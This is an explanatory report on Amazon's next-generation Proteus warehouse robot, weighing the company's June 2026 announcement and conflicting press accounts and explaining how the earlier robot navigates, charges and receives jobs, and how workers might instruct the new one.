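# Amazon's June 2026 Proteus robot: plain-language instructions and what it does on its own

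## What Amazon announced and what visitors saw

Proteus is a low, wheeled robot that Amazon uses to move heavy carts in its warehouses. It drives under a cart, lifts it and carries it across floors where people are also working. Amazon unveiled the first version (the earlier Proteus) in June 2022 and had it running at 25 US sites by June 2026. On 4 June 2026, at an event in Dartford, east of London, Amazon announced a second version (the new Proteus). It wants employees to direct the new Proteus in ordinary language, and wants the robot to work throughout a building, whereas the earlier Proteus stays near the trucks. At the time, Amazon was still piloting the new Proteus in its own labs. Press accounts disagree on whether anyone at the event saw it.

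### Why a warehouse needs something to push carts

A fulfillment center is a warehouse where people and machines store goods, pick and pack them for each order, and ship them. Goods often go to another warehouse first. *Amazon's Robot Revolution* (Luis Feliz Leon, 2026) describes one in Coventry, where workers break down bulk shipments for distribution to fulfillment centers.

Amazon's Dartford fulfillment center, LCY3, stands on the site of a former power station, takes its code from London City airport and covers about 547,000 square feet of ground, according to Kent Online's *First look inside Amazon's huge Dartford Crossing warehouse*. Which?'s *Amazon uncovered* reports that it has four floors and handles hundreds of thousands of orders a day. Roselyne Min's Euronews report from the June event, *Inside Amazon’s busiest European warehouse*, puts the facility at more than 216,000 square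 metres, which is roughly the footprint (about 51,000 square metres) multiplied by the four floors.

Min's report also describes how an order moves through the building. Workers stock incoming items into tall yellow storage towers called pods. On each storage floor, about 1,660 flat blue robots, which Amazon calls Hercules, carry about 21,700 pods behind a barrier that visitors may not cross. Workers pick the ordered items from the pods and pack them at more than 200 stations per floor. A conveyor then carries each parcel through a scanner, which measures it, reads its label and assigns it to a lane for a delivery station, the local site that handles final delivery. The building has 32 kilometres of conveyor belt.

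Even 32 kilometres of conveyor belt doesn't cover every route. Parcels still have to get from the end of a lane to the right truck, and containers have to get from the truck to a workstation or from one workstation to the next. Much of this travels by cart, a tall wheeled frame that holds packages or containers. Amazon said in the June announcement that a loaded cart can weigh close to 400 kilograms. Moving carts involves pushing, lifting and a lot of walking during a shift. The earlier Proteus took over some of this work in the dock area, where workers load and unload trucks. In an account of a tour of its robotics headquarters, Amazon described the robots' task as bringing heavy carts of packages to be loaded for delivery.

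Proteus is an autonomous mobile robot, which means that it finds its own way with sensors and a map and needs no tracks or floor markers. In an article written in the robot's voice, Amazon explained "autonomous" as the ability to work independently and safely around people. Working safely around people was the new part in 2022. Christine Mui (2022) reported in *Fortune*, in *The Amazon robots are here*, that Proteus, unlike Amazon's previous models, would not have to stay in caged-off areas. "Autonomous" here refers to how the robot gets from one place to another. The 2026 announcement centers on a separate matter, which is who decides which cart should go where, and when.

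### The announcement

Amazon announced that workers can give the new Proteus a job in plain, conversational language, without technical commands or a programming interface. The company did not specify whether they would speak or type. Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said the employee tells the robot what needs doing and "it figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Amazon also wants to expand where the robot can go, so that it can work anywhere items need moving. Its examples were carrying containers as they arrive at a site, transferring them between workstations, and helping employees at delivery sites as well as fulfillment centers.

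The coverage doesn't make clear how much of this existed in June 2026, partly because Amazon's own announcement was inconsistent. Amazon wrote that it had designed the robot to do these things, was piloting it in its labs, and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. But in a photo caption on the same page, it wrote that the new Proteus "can now operate anywhere across Amazon fulfillment sites." Some of the press also used the present tense. The Robot Report wrote in *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) that Proteus "now has natural-language ability", and Gizmodo titled its article *Amazon Now Has a Warehouse Robot That Understands Human Language*, though both articles also mention the lab pilot. The Next Web wrote in *Amazon’s new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026) that the robot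 "is not shipping yet."

The body text is a better guide than the caption because it gives a specific status and date, while the caption is publicity. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, also used the future tense at the event. In remarks printed by the trade magazine Logistics Manager, he said that with the new system "we'll be able to deploy" the robots anywhere material has to move, from goods coming in to goods going out. So the claims about understanding ordinary language and working throughout the building describe what Amazon expects the robot to do in a working warehouse.

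Reports differ on a few smaller facts. Amazon said the earlier Proteus was at 25 US sites, and most outlets repeated that number. The Robot Report gives 24 and also credits Amazon. Since both numbers come from Amazon, the 25 on its own page is the one to use. The first unveiling was in 2022, not 2024; Mui's article, dated 22 June 2022, places it in that same week. Amazon gave the figure of nearly 400 kilograms for the carts that the earlier robot moves. Min applied it to the new robot, which may well be right, since Amazon expects the new one to move heavy carts too, but the written announcement contains no separate load figure for it.

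### Which Proteus was at Dartford

More than a hundred journalists and creators came to LCY3 for the event, and they left behind two incompatible impressions of what was there.

James Davey (2026), in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push*, reported from Dartford for Reuters that Amazon "showcased the next-generation Proteus robot." An AFP photograph published above *Amazon unveils robotic AI warehouse in UK* (2026) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn appears to support his account. According to its caption, Amazon's "next-generation Proteus robot works" during the second day of the event. But Min, who toured the building, reported that Euronews saw the previous generation of Proteus, which is in use in the United States, and that Amazon did not present the newer version during the demonstration.

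The Reuters sentence doesn't establish that the new robot was on the floor. Amazon could have showcased it with a speech and a video, and Davey doesn't describe anything it did. The photograph with his article shows robots in action at LCY3 on 4 June, but Reuters captioned them only as "Proteus transportation robots" and didn't specify a generation. His text and the caption are consistent with visitors seeing earlier robots at work and a presentation about the new one.

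Dawn's article repeats Reuters' text almost line for line, so it doesn't add a second reporter who saw the new machine. Only the picture and caption came from AFP. That caption is therefore the only direct statement that the new Proteus was running in Dartford. Photographers at company events often have to rely on the company's description of what they are photographing, and Amazon's news that day was the next-generation Proteus, so the caption could easily have mislabelled a picture of the earlier robot.

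AFP doesn't seem to have photographed something that came out after Min had gone, despite the mention of a "second day". Dawn's page gives its last update as 8:39 a.m. on 5 June. If that is Pakistani time, it was 4:39 a.m. in England, so the photographer can hardly have taken the picture later than 4 June, the day Min and Davey were writing about.

Min's account is better supported. She distinguished between the two generations, said which one she saw, and noted that the one Amazon was promoting was absent. A reporter might write "next-generation" by accident after hearing the phrase all morning, but is much less likely to report the new robot's absence by accident. Her version also fits Amazon's own statement that the new robot was in lab trials. A commercial tie to Amazon would give Euronews a motive to flatter the launch, and Min's sentence is the least flattering one in the coverage.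 Two weeks after her report, the site published *Inside Amazon’s vision for AI, robotics and jobs in Europe* (2026), which Amazon paid for and controlled. According to its label, the newsroom had no part in it.

She is still the only witness cited here. Euronews' German article *Amazon plant zehn Milliarden für Europa* (2026) also carries her byline, so it isn't a second witness's account. No other attendee's account of the demonstration has turned up in the German, French, Spanish or Italian press, although one may well exist, given how many guests were there. Logistics Manager quoted Brady from the event at some length but didn't describe a demonstration.

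The AFP caption could still be correct. Visitors may have gone round in groups and seen different machines. The two generations may also look alike, since Amazon's announcement describes new abilities but no new body. If most of the change is in software, a photograph cannot show which version is running. Most likely, though, visitors to Dartford saw earlier Proteus robots while Amazon's executives talked about the new version.

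None of these reports describes an employee asking a robot in ordinary words to do something and the robot then doing it, so they don't show whether the new robot can follow such an instruction. If AFP's caption is correct, a new Proteus was working on 4 June, but the caption doesn't identify who or what had given it the job.

### The timetable

Amazon plans to introduce the new Proteus in Europe in the first half of 2027, but it named no country or building. The Next Web imagined a worker "in Dartford or Hamburg" talking to the robot, but those places were the writer's examples. Dartford hosted the event, and Hamburg already has another of Amazon's new robots. Amazon gave no date for anywhere else, including the United States, where all the sites it listed for the earlier Proteus are. If that list is complete, the European staff who receive the new robot will not have worked beside the earlier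 one.

*Warehouse Robots At Your Service* (2026), in the July 2026 issue of the trade magazine Inbound Logistics, repeated the June plan for a pilot in the labs followed by deployment in Europe, in nearly Amazon's own words. No later statement from Amazon has turned up about the pilot's results, the first sites or a firmer date, but the months to December were not searched exhaustively. The first half of 2027 is therefore best treated as the last known plan, and the lack of news should not count as evidence of a delay.

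### Ten billion euros and 25,000 jobs

Amazon announced the robot as part of a larger package. It said it would invest more than €10 billion over the next few years to expand and modernize its European fulfillment operations, and would add 25,000 people to its fulfillment center workforce in Europe "in the coming years." The package also includes Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that picks and stows items, and STARK, which lifts full containers off conveyors and onto carts. Logistics Manager described the whole sum as an investment in robotics and automation, but Amazon's description also includes expanding the network generally. Amazon gave no figure for Proteus. The Next Web pointed out that the company had forecast capital spending of $200 billion for 2026 alone. The European plan, at about $11.6 billion over several years, is less than 6 percent of that.

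The Next Web took the 25,000 figure as Amazon's advance answer to the question about robots and jobs, but reporters still asked it. Gizmodo recalled an October 2025 *New York Times* report on leaked internal documents. According to the documents, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027, and its robotics team had the ultimate goal of automating 75 percent of operations. Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel said at the time that the documents appeared to reflect one team's perspective and did not represent the company's overall hiring strategy.

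These two figures do not contradict each other. One is for Europe and the other for the United States, and, more importantly, the leaked number counts people Amazon would otherwise have needed to hire. A company whose sales are growing can take on 25,000 people and still employ far fewer than it would have without the robots. Amazon could therefore keep its promise of a larger workforce even if the leaked documents are accurate, but keeping it wouldn't refute the critics. New buildings can bring both jobs and robots. Six days after the Dartford event, *Amazon UK investment hits £1bn, adds 4,000 jobs* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reported 4,000 new jobs at two sites in Northamptonshire and noted the thousands of robots running Amazon's newest warehouse floors.

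The Safety Mag's *Amazon launches worker robot that takes conversational instructions* reported the launch alongside layoffs among Amazon's office staff. That same week, Amazon software engineer Patrick Schloesser told a committee in Seattle that the company had laid off 30,000 corporate employees in eight months. The article presents the number as his claim, and it does not include warehouse jobs. The article also cites Amazon's own research, which found that a highly automated fulfillment center in Louisiana needed 30 percent more employees in various roles because of its robots. Amazon has an interest in that finding, and one building cannot show what happens across a network. The company also pledged $1 billion for retraining.

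Min noted that labour organisations and some researchers have also warned that automation can push workers who keep their jobs to match the pace of machines. Brady told her that Amazon builds its machines "to match the rates of people in their natural movements." He added that more robots would free employees for tasks that need judgment, such as spotting a leaking pallet of Nutella before a robot drives it through the sorting area and spreads chocolate everywhere.

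## How the earlier Proteus moves a cart

Amazon has published much more about the earlier Proteus than about the new one. Its engineers explained parts of the design in 2022, and the company later described the robot's workday in the article written in the robot's voice. These sources cover most of a work cycle, from receiving a job to returning for the next cart, but contain little about the software that assigns jobs.

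### One trip, step by step

A trip starts with a transport job, which Amazon says comes from the warehouse management system. This software determines what work is needed in a building and sends it to people and machines. When a truck is due, for example, the system sends a robot to bring a cart to it. Amazon hasn't published what the order contains, but it almost certainly includes at least which cart to move, where it is, where it should go and by when.

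By then the cart has been filled by Cardinal, a robotic arm that stands at the bottom of a chute. Amazon says the arm picks one package out of the pile with suction, reads the label and places the package in the right cart. It can handle packages of up to 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms). When Amazon tested the two machines together near Nashville, Cardinal put packages for the same zip code into the same cart. Because everything in the cart is going the same way, Proteus can move the cart as one object without any information about the packages.

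Proteus then drives to the cart. The Robot Report described this step about two months after the 2022 unveiling, citing John Enright, a principal engineer at Amazon Robotics. The robot's general navigation brings it to roughly the right spot, where it switches to high-precision lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to find the cart. The extra step makes sense on a floor where people also push carts, because a cart may be slightly away from its recorded position.

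Proteus gets under a cart in two movements. It first drives a small S-curve to correct any sideways error, then goes straight in. Like a car parking at a kerb, it can't slide sideways, so it has to steer one way and then back. It fits under the cart because it is only 7.8 inches (just under 20 centimetres) tall.

The robot then lifts the cart. Amazon says the robot can lift nearly 900 pounds (about 400 kilograms) and the heaviest carts weigh 800 pounds (363 kilograms), which leaves a margin of somewhat under 100 pounds. The cart weight Amazon gave in June 2026, close to 400 kilograms, would leave almost no margin. The carts may have become heavier, but more likely someone gave the robot's lifting limit as the cart's weight, since the two figures are nearly identical in kilograms. TechRadar's *Amazon's fully autonomous Proteus robot is ready to move your Prime Day* pointed out that Amazon's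 launch video gave no limit, but the video did show a loaded cart staying upright as the robot rolled forward.

Proteus carries the cart on its back across the open dock floor towards the trucks. It may not go all the way in one trip. Enright said the robot stores and sorts carts as well as moving them, and that it carries each one to a storage location. A cart that Cardinal fills early probably waits in one of these locations until its truck arrives. WIRED reported that workers transfer the packages from the containers into the trucks.

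Proteus then goes back to Cardinal for the next cart. None of these accounts explains how an empty cart gets into position under the arm so that Cardinal can continue.

The robot can drive around a box if there is room, but it has no arm to move one. An engineer quoted in Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is Testing an Autonomous and Collaborative Robot* said that such a robot waits for an employee to clear the way. WIRED reported that Proteus shows different colours on its LED mouth when it is stuck, and heart-shaped eyes when it has finished a task as planned. Del Rey (2024), in *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout*, described a worker near Nashville steering a stalled mobile robot with a joystick, but didn't say which of the building's several models it was. Amazon also advertised for an engineer on the Proteus software team whose possible tasks included "remote diagnostics, recovery and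 control", which shows that it was working on remote help for Proteus.

### How the robot works out where it is

The robot needs a good estimate of its own position at every step of the trip. Satellite navigation works poorly indoors, and Amazon's older mobile robots get their position from markers on the floor. Proteus uses simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a family of methods in which a robot builds a map from its sensor readings while working out its place on that map.

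A robot needs a map to find its position, and it needs its position to add anything to the map. SLAM handles this by working in small steps. The robot scans its surroundings to start the map, then moves a little and scans again. Most of the new scan overlaps with the old one, so the software can line the two up, calculate how far the robot has moved, and add whatever has just come into view. Small errors build up with each step. When the robot returns to a place it has already mapped, the mismatch between the new scan and the map shows how large the errors have become, and the software can adjust its record of the whole route to fit.

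Once a good map exists, the robot's everyday task is easier because it only has to locate itself on the map. Amazon compares this to GPS, which fairly describes the result, but the robot doesn't use an outside signal to find its position. Instead, it combines a running count of how far its wheels have turned with a comparison between what its sensors detect and what the map contains.

To see how the two work together, suppose the robot starts from a known point and drives straight down an aisle. The numbers in this example are invented because Amazon has published none for Proteus.

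- The wheels have turned far enough for 20.00 metres. Wheels slip, so this figure has a typical error of 30 centimetres.
- The map has a column at the 26.00-metre mark, and the lidar measures 6.20 metres to it. This puts the robot at 19.80 metres, with a typical error of 10 centimetres.

The software shouldn't simply believe the lidar, because the wheel count also contains some information. Nor should it take the midpoint, because the lidar is more accurate. The standard solution is to weight each figure by one divided by the square of its typical error. That gives 1/0.30² ≈ 11 for the wheels and 1/0.10² = 100 for the lidar, so the lidar gets 100/111, or 90 percent, of the weight. The corrected position is 20.00 − 0.90 × 0.20 = 19.82 metres. The typical error of the combined figure is 1/√111, or about 9.5 centimetres, which is slightly better than the lidar achieves alone. (This is the correction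 step of a Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation.)

As the robot drives on, its position error grows again. If the wheels keep slipping at random and at the same rate, another five metres will raise the typical error to about 18 centimetres, and the next lidar reading will bring it back under 10. With regular corrections, the error hardly depends on how far the robot has driven that day. If the robot tracked its position from its wheels alone, the error would reach about 67 centimetres after 100 metres and more than two metres after a kilometre, which is too much for a robot that has to fit between the wheels of a cart.

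The column in this example does the job of a floor marker because it stays in one place, the map records its position, and the robot can measure its distance from the column. Walls and door frames work too. SLAM needs no markers along the route because the building already has enough fixed features for the mapping run to record.

A real robot also has to estimate its sideways position and the direction it is facing. Direction needs more precision, since an error of one degree puts a robot 35 centimetres off to the side after 20 metres. The lidar returns only a large set of distances, and the software has to work out which part of the map they fit. Two similar aisles can produce nearly the same readings, so many systems track more than one possible position. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) describes SLAM software as building a probability distribution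 over all the robot's likely locations.

A robot can find its position on a map with a particle filter. The software scatters many guesses at the robot's position over the map, checks how well the live readings fit each one, drops the poor guesses and makes more near the good ones. As the robot moves, the guesses gather around its true position. In the experiment in *Cloud-Based Autonomous Indoor Navigation* (2019), one robot made a map from laser readings and wheel movement and shared it with a second robot, which used a particle filter to find its own position on that map.

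*Managing a Fleet of Autonomous Mobile Robots (AMR) using Cloud Robotics Platform* (2017) describes a similar arrangement with three small robots in a laboratory. The researchers made the map first, and each robot then used a low-power netbook with 2 gigabytes of memory to locate itself on the map and avoid obstacles. Finding a position on a finished map evidently doesn't take much computing power, at least in one room.

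Amazon probably also shares maps between its robots. An Amazon job advert reposted on AbilityLinks, with a deadline in June 2026, was for an engineer to help with "a SLAM system shared across an autonomous robot fleet." Its description of the work doesn't name Proteus, but the wording is almost the same as in the advert for the Proteus software team. With shared maps, a new robot wouldn't have to map the building itself, and if one robot detected a moved barrier, all the others could receive the update. Amazon hasn't disclosed how often it updates its maps or whether a working Proteus changes them as it drives.

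All of this is hard to do in the dock area. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that finding a position with SLAM is still difficult where a lot is moving, and that operators often install equipment in the building to make it easier. A dock is full of carts that have recently moved, so they don't match the map. They can also hide the walls, which do match it, from a sensor so close to the floor.

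Enright explained that storage locations have a custom-made target on the ground, which Amazon calls "fiducial plus", and that Proteus uses it to find the location and correct its position to the millimetre. Amazon's statement that Proteus needs no stickers is therefore too broad. It may be true when the robot drives across the floor, if it uses the targets only where it puts a cart down. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* describes this combination as common in warehouses, with one method for getting close and a short-range sensor, such as one that follows a magnetic strip, for the exact stop.

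Amazon had worked with floor targets for years. *Integrated obstacle detection and payload centering sensor system* (Shydo, 2018), an Amazon patent, describes a drive unit that photographs a marker on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Amazon applied for it in 2016, so it was more likely meant for the marker-following robots than for Proteus, and it doesn't show how Proteus reads its targets. No patent that names Proteus has turned up.

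### Sensors and computers

Only some details of Proteus's hardware are public. The robot has cameras, and its lidar sensors scan nearby people and objects in 3D. Texas Instruments' *Amazon Robotics and TI* (2024) names two of the company's processors and a microcontroller in the robot and credits them mainly with helping it detect and avoid people. Amazon's job advert for the Proteus team mentions an operating system based on JetPack, a software kit for NVIDIA's robot computers. The robot may well use both companies' chips, with NVIDIA's for mapping and machine learning and Texas Instruments' for safety, but neither source confirms that division.

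The advert describes the mapping, perception, motion planning and control software as "onboard", so the robot doesn't need a central computer to steer it around a box. NVIDIA (2023) reported that Amazon used NVIDIA's Isaac Sim software to build detailed simulations and speed up the introduction of Proteus in fulfillment centers.

### Charging and upkeep

Proteus works two shifts of about 10 hours a day. About every two hours, it backs into a charging dock for about 15 minutes. Over 20 hours, charging takes about 2¼ to 2½ hours, or 11 to 12.5 percent of the time, depending on whether the two-hour interval includes the charge. That leaves about 17½ hours for work.

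At 11 percent, about one robot in nine is charging at any moment, so a site needs nine robots to keep eight on the floor. With perfect timing, those nine could share a single dock. Amazon has docks throughout the building, which cuts the driving to and from them. A dock has to supply power at about eight times the robot's average rate of use to replace two hours' worth of energy in 15 minutes. Less power would be enough if the robot runs its battery down during the day and recharges fully in the four hours between its shifts, but Amazon hasn't said whether it does.

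Amazon employs "floor monitors" who look for spilled liquid and stray objects in the robots' area. Every 13 weeks, technicians take each Proteus apart for maintenance. By then, a robot that has worked both shifts every day has spent about 1,800 hours on shift, including roughly 800 stops to charge. Conor Vance, a mechatronics technician at the Nashville site, told Amazon that his team cleans the cameras, sensors and wheels, wipes the robot down with alcohol pads, connects it to a computer for diagnostic tests and replaces faulty parts. The robot may also go to a diagnostic center to have its cameras tested.

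Vance compared a robot with dirty lenses to a person without glasses. If dirt degrades the sensor readings, the robot has to rely more on its wheel count to estimate its position, which is less accurate. Worn wheels make the count worse. A wheel that has lost 1 percent of its diameter covers 1 percent less ground per turn, so unless someone recalibrates it, the count will be 20 centimetres too high after 20 metres. Random slips partly cancel out over a long drive, but this error grows with distance. Accurate navigation therefore depends on cleaning lenses and changing wheels, though Amazon presents this work mostly as an example of the jobs that robots create.

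### The robot chose the path but not the work

In 2022 Amazon called Proteus "fully autonomous" and wrote in the same announcement that it had built the robot "to be automatically directed to perform its work". In other words, the robot received its work from elsewhere and carried it out without a driver.

The earlier Proteus carried out a large part of the job itself. Mikell Taylor, who led the Proteus programme, told a conference in Boston that year that "it's not enough to make something autonomous from Point A to Point B." She wanted what she called "endpoint automation", Contreras reported in *Amazon Robotics Details Development of Proteus Mobile Robot*, meaning that the robot must also handle its load without help from the start of a mission to the end. A robot that drove to a cart and then waited for someone to hitch it up would not have met that standard. She wanted people and robots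 to work in parallel, without the robot needing a person to complete its task.

The earlier Proteus could already plan its route, change it when something was in the way, line itself up with a cart, lift the cart and put it down. It could also drive to a charger and connect itself. Amazon describes the robot finding the nearest dock, but that account is written as a robot's diary and may leave out software that assigns the docks.

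The warehouse management system decided which cart to move, where to take it and when, because it had the necessary information. A robot on the dock floor can detect a cart, but it can't use lidar to find out which truck is late. Taylor also stressed that the robot was one part of a larger system. The processes before and after it kept changing, she said, so her team had to work closely with the people in charge of them.

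Some software must also sit between the warehouse management system and the individual robots, to choose which free robot gets each job and to stop two robots with carts from using the same gap at once. Amazon's public descriptions of Proteus don't describe this layer, but Expertini's *Software Development Engineer II*, a repost of an Amazon advert for the Proteus motion team, mentions separate groups for SLAM, "Fleet Management" and "Coordination Services" that the new engineer will work with. The advert also refers to thousands of autonomous robots. Even 2,000 would average 80 at each of the 25 US sites, far too many to run without software to divide the jobs and floor space among them.

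Dresser promised that the new Proteus would work out its route, priority and timing. The earlier robot already worked out its own route, while the building's software set priority and timing. In Amazon's account of the robot's working day, no employee on the floor gives it a job.

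## How a worker gives the new Proteus an instruction

The earlier Proteus gets its jobs from the building's software, without workers having to instruct it. Amazon promised that an employee could give the new Proteus a job by describing it as they would to a colleague, "with no technical commands and no programming interface."

Much of Amazon's explanation describes what the worker won't need. Amazon didn't give a sample instruction for the new Proteus. One of its photographs has a caption about the robot "taking direction from employees through conversational prompts", but Amazon describes the picture as showing employees in safety vests gathered around a robot and observing it.

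### Typed, most likely

Amazon describes the instructions as text, though its announcement doesn't specify whether the worker types or speaks. In its summary of everything it presented at the event, Amazon wrote that employees can direct Proteus with "plain, conversational text-based prompts." In its email newsletter of 6 June, Amazon (2026) wrote of "simple, conversational text prompts."

The newsletter probably took its wording from the summary, so the two count as one statement. Amazon was already using the phrase "text-based prompts" on launch day, so it wasn't a later correction. PPC Land (2026), a trade site for marketers, attributed the phrase to Amazon in an article dated 4 June.

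The summary is not carefully written, and has the same premature "can now" as the photo caption in the main announcement. Still, somebody had to add the detail "text-based", and a publicist had no obvious reason to invent it, since a robot that takes spoken orders makes a better story, as the headlines showed. In The Verge, *Amazon develops a warehouse robot that workers can speak to* (Hart, 2026) mentions speech in its title but only "language" in the article itself. The Next Web's article opened with "you talk to it."

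Cord Cutters News' *Amazon's New Robot Takes Voice Commands & Is Rolling Out* went furthest in describing the instructions as spoken, with "everyday spoken instructions" in its first sentence. That article makes the same points as The Next Web's in nearly the same order, and both end by considering whether the robot will do as well on a real floor as in a lab. Its "voice commands" may therefore be a literal reading of The Next Web's figure of speech. Davey, who reported from Dartford for Reuters, wrote only of "conversational prompts". None of these writers describes hearing anyone speak to a robot. Dresser's line "You tell it what needs to be done" may have encouraged the spoken reading, but "tell" can also refer to typed instructions.

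Workers will most likely type their instructions. "Text-based" could still cover dictation, since a phone can turn speech into text before an app receives it. The system Amazon described was in lab trials, and Amazon could add a microphone before 2027.

### In 2025 the plan was for robots that hear

On 4 June 2025, exactly a year before the Dartford event, Amazon set out the idea of instructing its robots in ordinary language. It announced a new team for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with several steps instead of only producing text or images. The team would build a framework that let robots "hear, understand natural language, reason about it, and act autonomously," Amazon wrote.

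Amazon said the team was part of Amazon Robotics, but SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s secretive research lab is developing robots with integrated agentic AI software* (2025) placed it at Lab126, the unit that helped develop the Kindle and the Echo speaker. The two groups may have shared the work. Yesh Dattatreya, the manager who spoke to the press about it, came from Amazon Robotics.

Amazon gave two examples of what an operator might say, both involving totes (storage bins). One was to "pick all items in the yellow tote to your left" and put them in a gray tote. The other was "Load the trailer with all totes in the loading area."

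Neither command suits Proteus. The first needs an arm, which Proteus doesn't have. The second is closer to what Proteus does, but it lifts carts, not loose totes, and people do the loading at the sites that use the earlier robot. Amazon nevertheless named Proteus in the same passage as the kind of system the new software would turn into "versatile assistants capable of moving heavy objects in tight spaces." SiliconANGLE reported another example from Amazon's presentation, in which robots would unload trailers and then fetch parts in need of repair.

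Amazon's announcement a year later was narrower. Amazon now used the term "text-based", where it had earlier used "hear". Instead of a versatile assistant, Dresser described an "assistant for material movement", a robot that does one kind of work in more places. Amazon also disclosed less about the technology. In 2025 it named vision-language models, which relate words to what a camera sees, and "policies that drive robotic actions". In 2026 it credited only "advances in AI", and PPC Land noted that the company didn't specify which type of model powered the conversational interface.

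In 2025 Dattatreya stressed that the work was at a very early stage and that Amazon hadn't decided what form the robots would take, how many it would deploy or when. By June 2026 Amazon was piloting a specific robot in a lab and had a launch window for it.

The new Proteus probably came at least in part from the 2025 team, because the team worked on this ability and Amazon had mentioned Proteus by name, but Amazon hasn't confirmed the connection. The 2025 text described a plan, so it doesn't establish that the 2026 robot uses a vision-language model.

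Amazon also hasn't explained what happened to the word "hear". The company does have speech recognition technology. At the same event in Dartford, it announced that Alexa+, the latest version of its voice assistant, would launch in 10 more countries in 2027. But speech is much harder to recognize in a warehouse than in a kitchen.

### Typing and talking on a warehouse floor

Speaking a request is faster than typing it. A twelve-word request takes about five seconds to say at a normal rate of 150 words a minute. Typing it on a phone at 35 to 40 words a minute takes around 20 seconds, and longer in gloves. Speaking also leaves the worker's hands free and eyes up, which is important on a floor with moving robots.

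Noise makes a spoken instruction harder to pick up, and how much harder depends mostly on where the microphone is. In open space, a voice loses about 6 decibels every time the distance doubles. For example, if a worker raises their voice to 70 decibels, measured one metre away, against background noise of 80 decibels (both levels are invented), a microphone on the robot two metres from the worker's mouth receives the voice at 64 decibels, 16 below the noise. A headset microphone 5 centimetres from the mouth receives it at about 96 decibels, 16 above the noise.

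Several microphones and good filtering can recover some of that difference, but Proteus is a poor place for a microphone. The earlier model is so low that a microphone on it would be close to the floor and the robot's motors, and under a loaded cart much of the time. The Verge wrote in a picture caption that the new robot's design hasn't changed much. A workable speech system would more likely use the microphone in a headset or handheld device, which would send the robot a message over the network.

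Warehouses have used headsets in this way for decades. In voice-directed picking, a computer reads out a location, and the worker goes there and confirms it by reading back a few digits posted on the shelf. This works despite noise partly because the computer has to recognize only a small set of words at any moment. A system that accepts ordinary conversation loses much of that advantage.

Developers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Even a low rate can cause errors in many instructions. For example, an instruction might have three words that matter, one each for the cart, the starting point and the destination. At a hypothetical error rate of 5 percent, and if errors are independent, the software would get all three words right 0.95³ of the time, or about 86 percent.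 Roughly one instruction in seven would contain an important error.

Software can catch some of these mistakes, such as a destination that doesn't exist. A mix-up between "door fifteen" and "door fifty" is harder to catch if the building has both.

Launching in Europe makes speech recognition even harder. Many warehouse employees there work in a second language, and recognition software tends to do worse with accents and languages that are rare in its training recordings. It can also get names and abbreviations wrong if they are used in only one building. Amazon hasn't published error rates from its own warehouses, and results from another workplace would be a weak substitute because the microphone, noise and speakers would differ.

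Typing avoids problems with noise and accents, but a worker can still mistype door 15 as door 16, which also exists. The worker can, however, reread the message before sending it. Someone who writes the local language badly might also be able to use their own, if the system accepts it. The message leaves a record of what the worker asked for, which will be useful when a cart turns up at the wrong door.

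Proteus moves loads of several hundred kilograms, so it seems reasonable for instructions to take longer to give if the worker can check them. This is less suitable for workers who need both hands for their job, because they would have to stop for every request.

### What the new interface replaces

Commanding the robots used to require custom software, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. Hart wrote that workers needed "specialized software", and that the new robot would interact "using language instead of code". Gizmodo contrasted plain language with technical commands and a programming interface. Cord Cutters News wrote that earlier models needed "more structured commands". None of the reporters named the software or described a worker using it.

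They may have inferred this from Amazon's phrase about technical commands and programming interfaces, which sounds like a contrast with the old robot. Amazon called the change "a major shift in how employees interact with it", but its announcement doesn't describe what employees did before. The earlier Proteus gets its jobs automatically, and so does Hercules, the robot that carries the storage pods. Hercules decides some of its own movements but, according to Amazon's article on its Shreveport site, "takes overall direction from centralized planning software."

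The reporters could still be partly right about specialized software. Somebody has to enter the storage locations and the rules for using them, and a supervisor who wants a cart moved out of turn presumably needs a screen to request it. But floor workers probably did not go from writing commands to chatting.

If so, ordinary language adds a way for floor staff to request work, alongside the jobs that the building's system generates. This is an inference from Amazon's separate accounts of the two robots, and Amazon hasn't confirmed it. But it fits the other big change, the move out of the dock area. The software can predict most of the work on the dock, but elsewhere in the building a person will often be the first to notice that something needs moving, such as when a workstation is about to run out of empty containers or someone has left a cart in an aisle. No system will have a job for the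 stray cart until somebody reports it, and a message to the robot could both report it and request the move.

Call buttons and tablets with a list of destinations are also a better comparison for plain-language instructions than code is. Other companies that run mobile robots often give their staff one of these, and neither takes programming. To request an empty cart at station 14, a worker can press a button there more quickly than they can give the instruction in a sentence, and the software can't misinterpret the button.

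Plain language becomes more useful than a button when a request has conditions or exceptions. A worker might want all the carts beside station 14 taken to the dock except the one with a torn label, and only after the lunch break. A form that could express all this would have too many fields to be practical. The new interface's usefulness will depend largely on how often workers make such requests and whether the software can handle them.

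### What Amazon has not disclosed

Amazon hasn't said which device a worker would use to send a text message. It could be a phone, a handheld scanner, a fixed terminal or a screen on the robot, and the choice would affect the worker's job. A worker would have to walk to a fixed terminal, which would offset some of the walking the robot is supposed to save. To use a screen on the robot, the worker would need the robot to be nearby already.

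The choice is tied to whether the worker addresses one robot or the whole fleet, which is also unknown. "You tell it what needs to be done" suggests a single robot. But a worker who needs a cart moved doesn't need a particular robot to do it, and the nearest one may be busy. A shared inbox, with software choosing the robot, would make more sense in a large building.

Amazon has not listed the languages the robot accepts either. It published its announcement in English and plans to start in Europe. A robot that accepts only English would be of limited use to much of the workforce in Germany or Spain, and accepting only German would still leave out some workers in a German warehouse.

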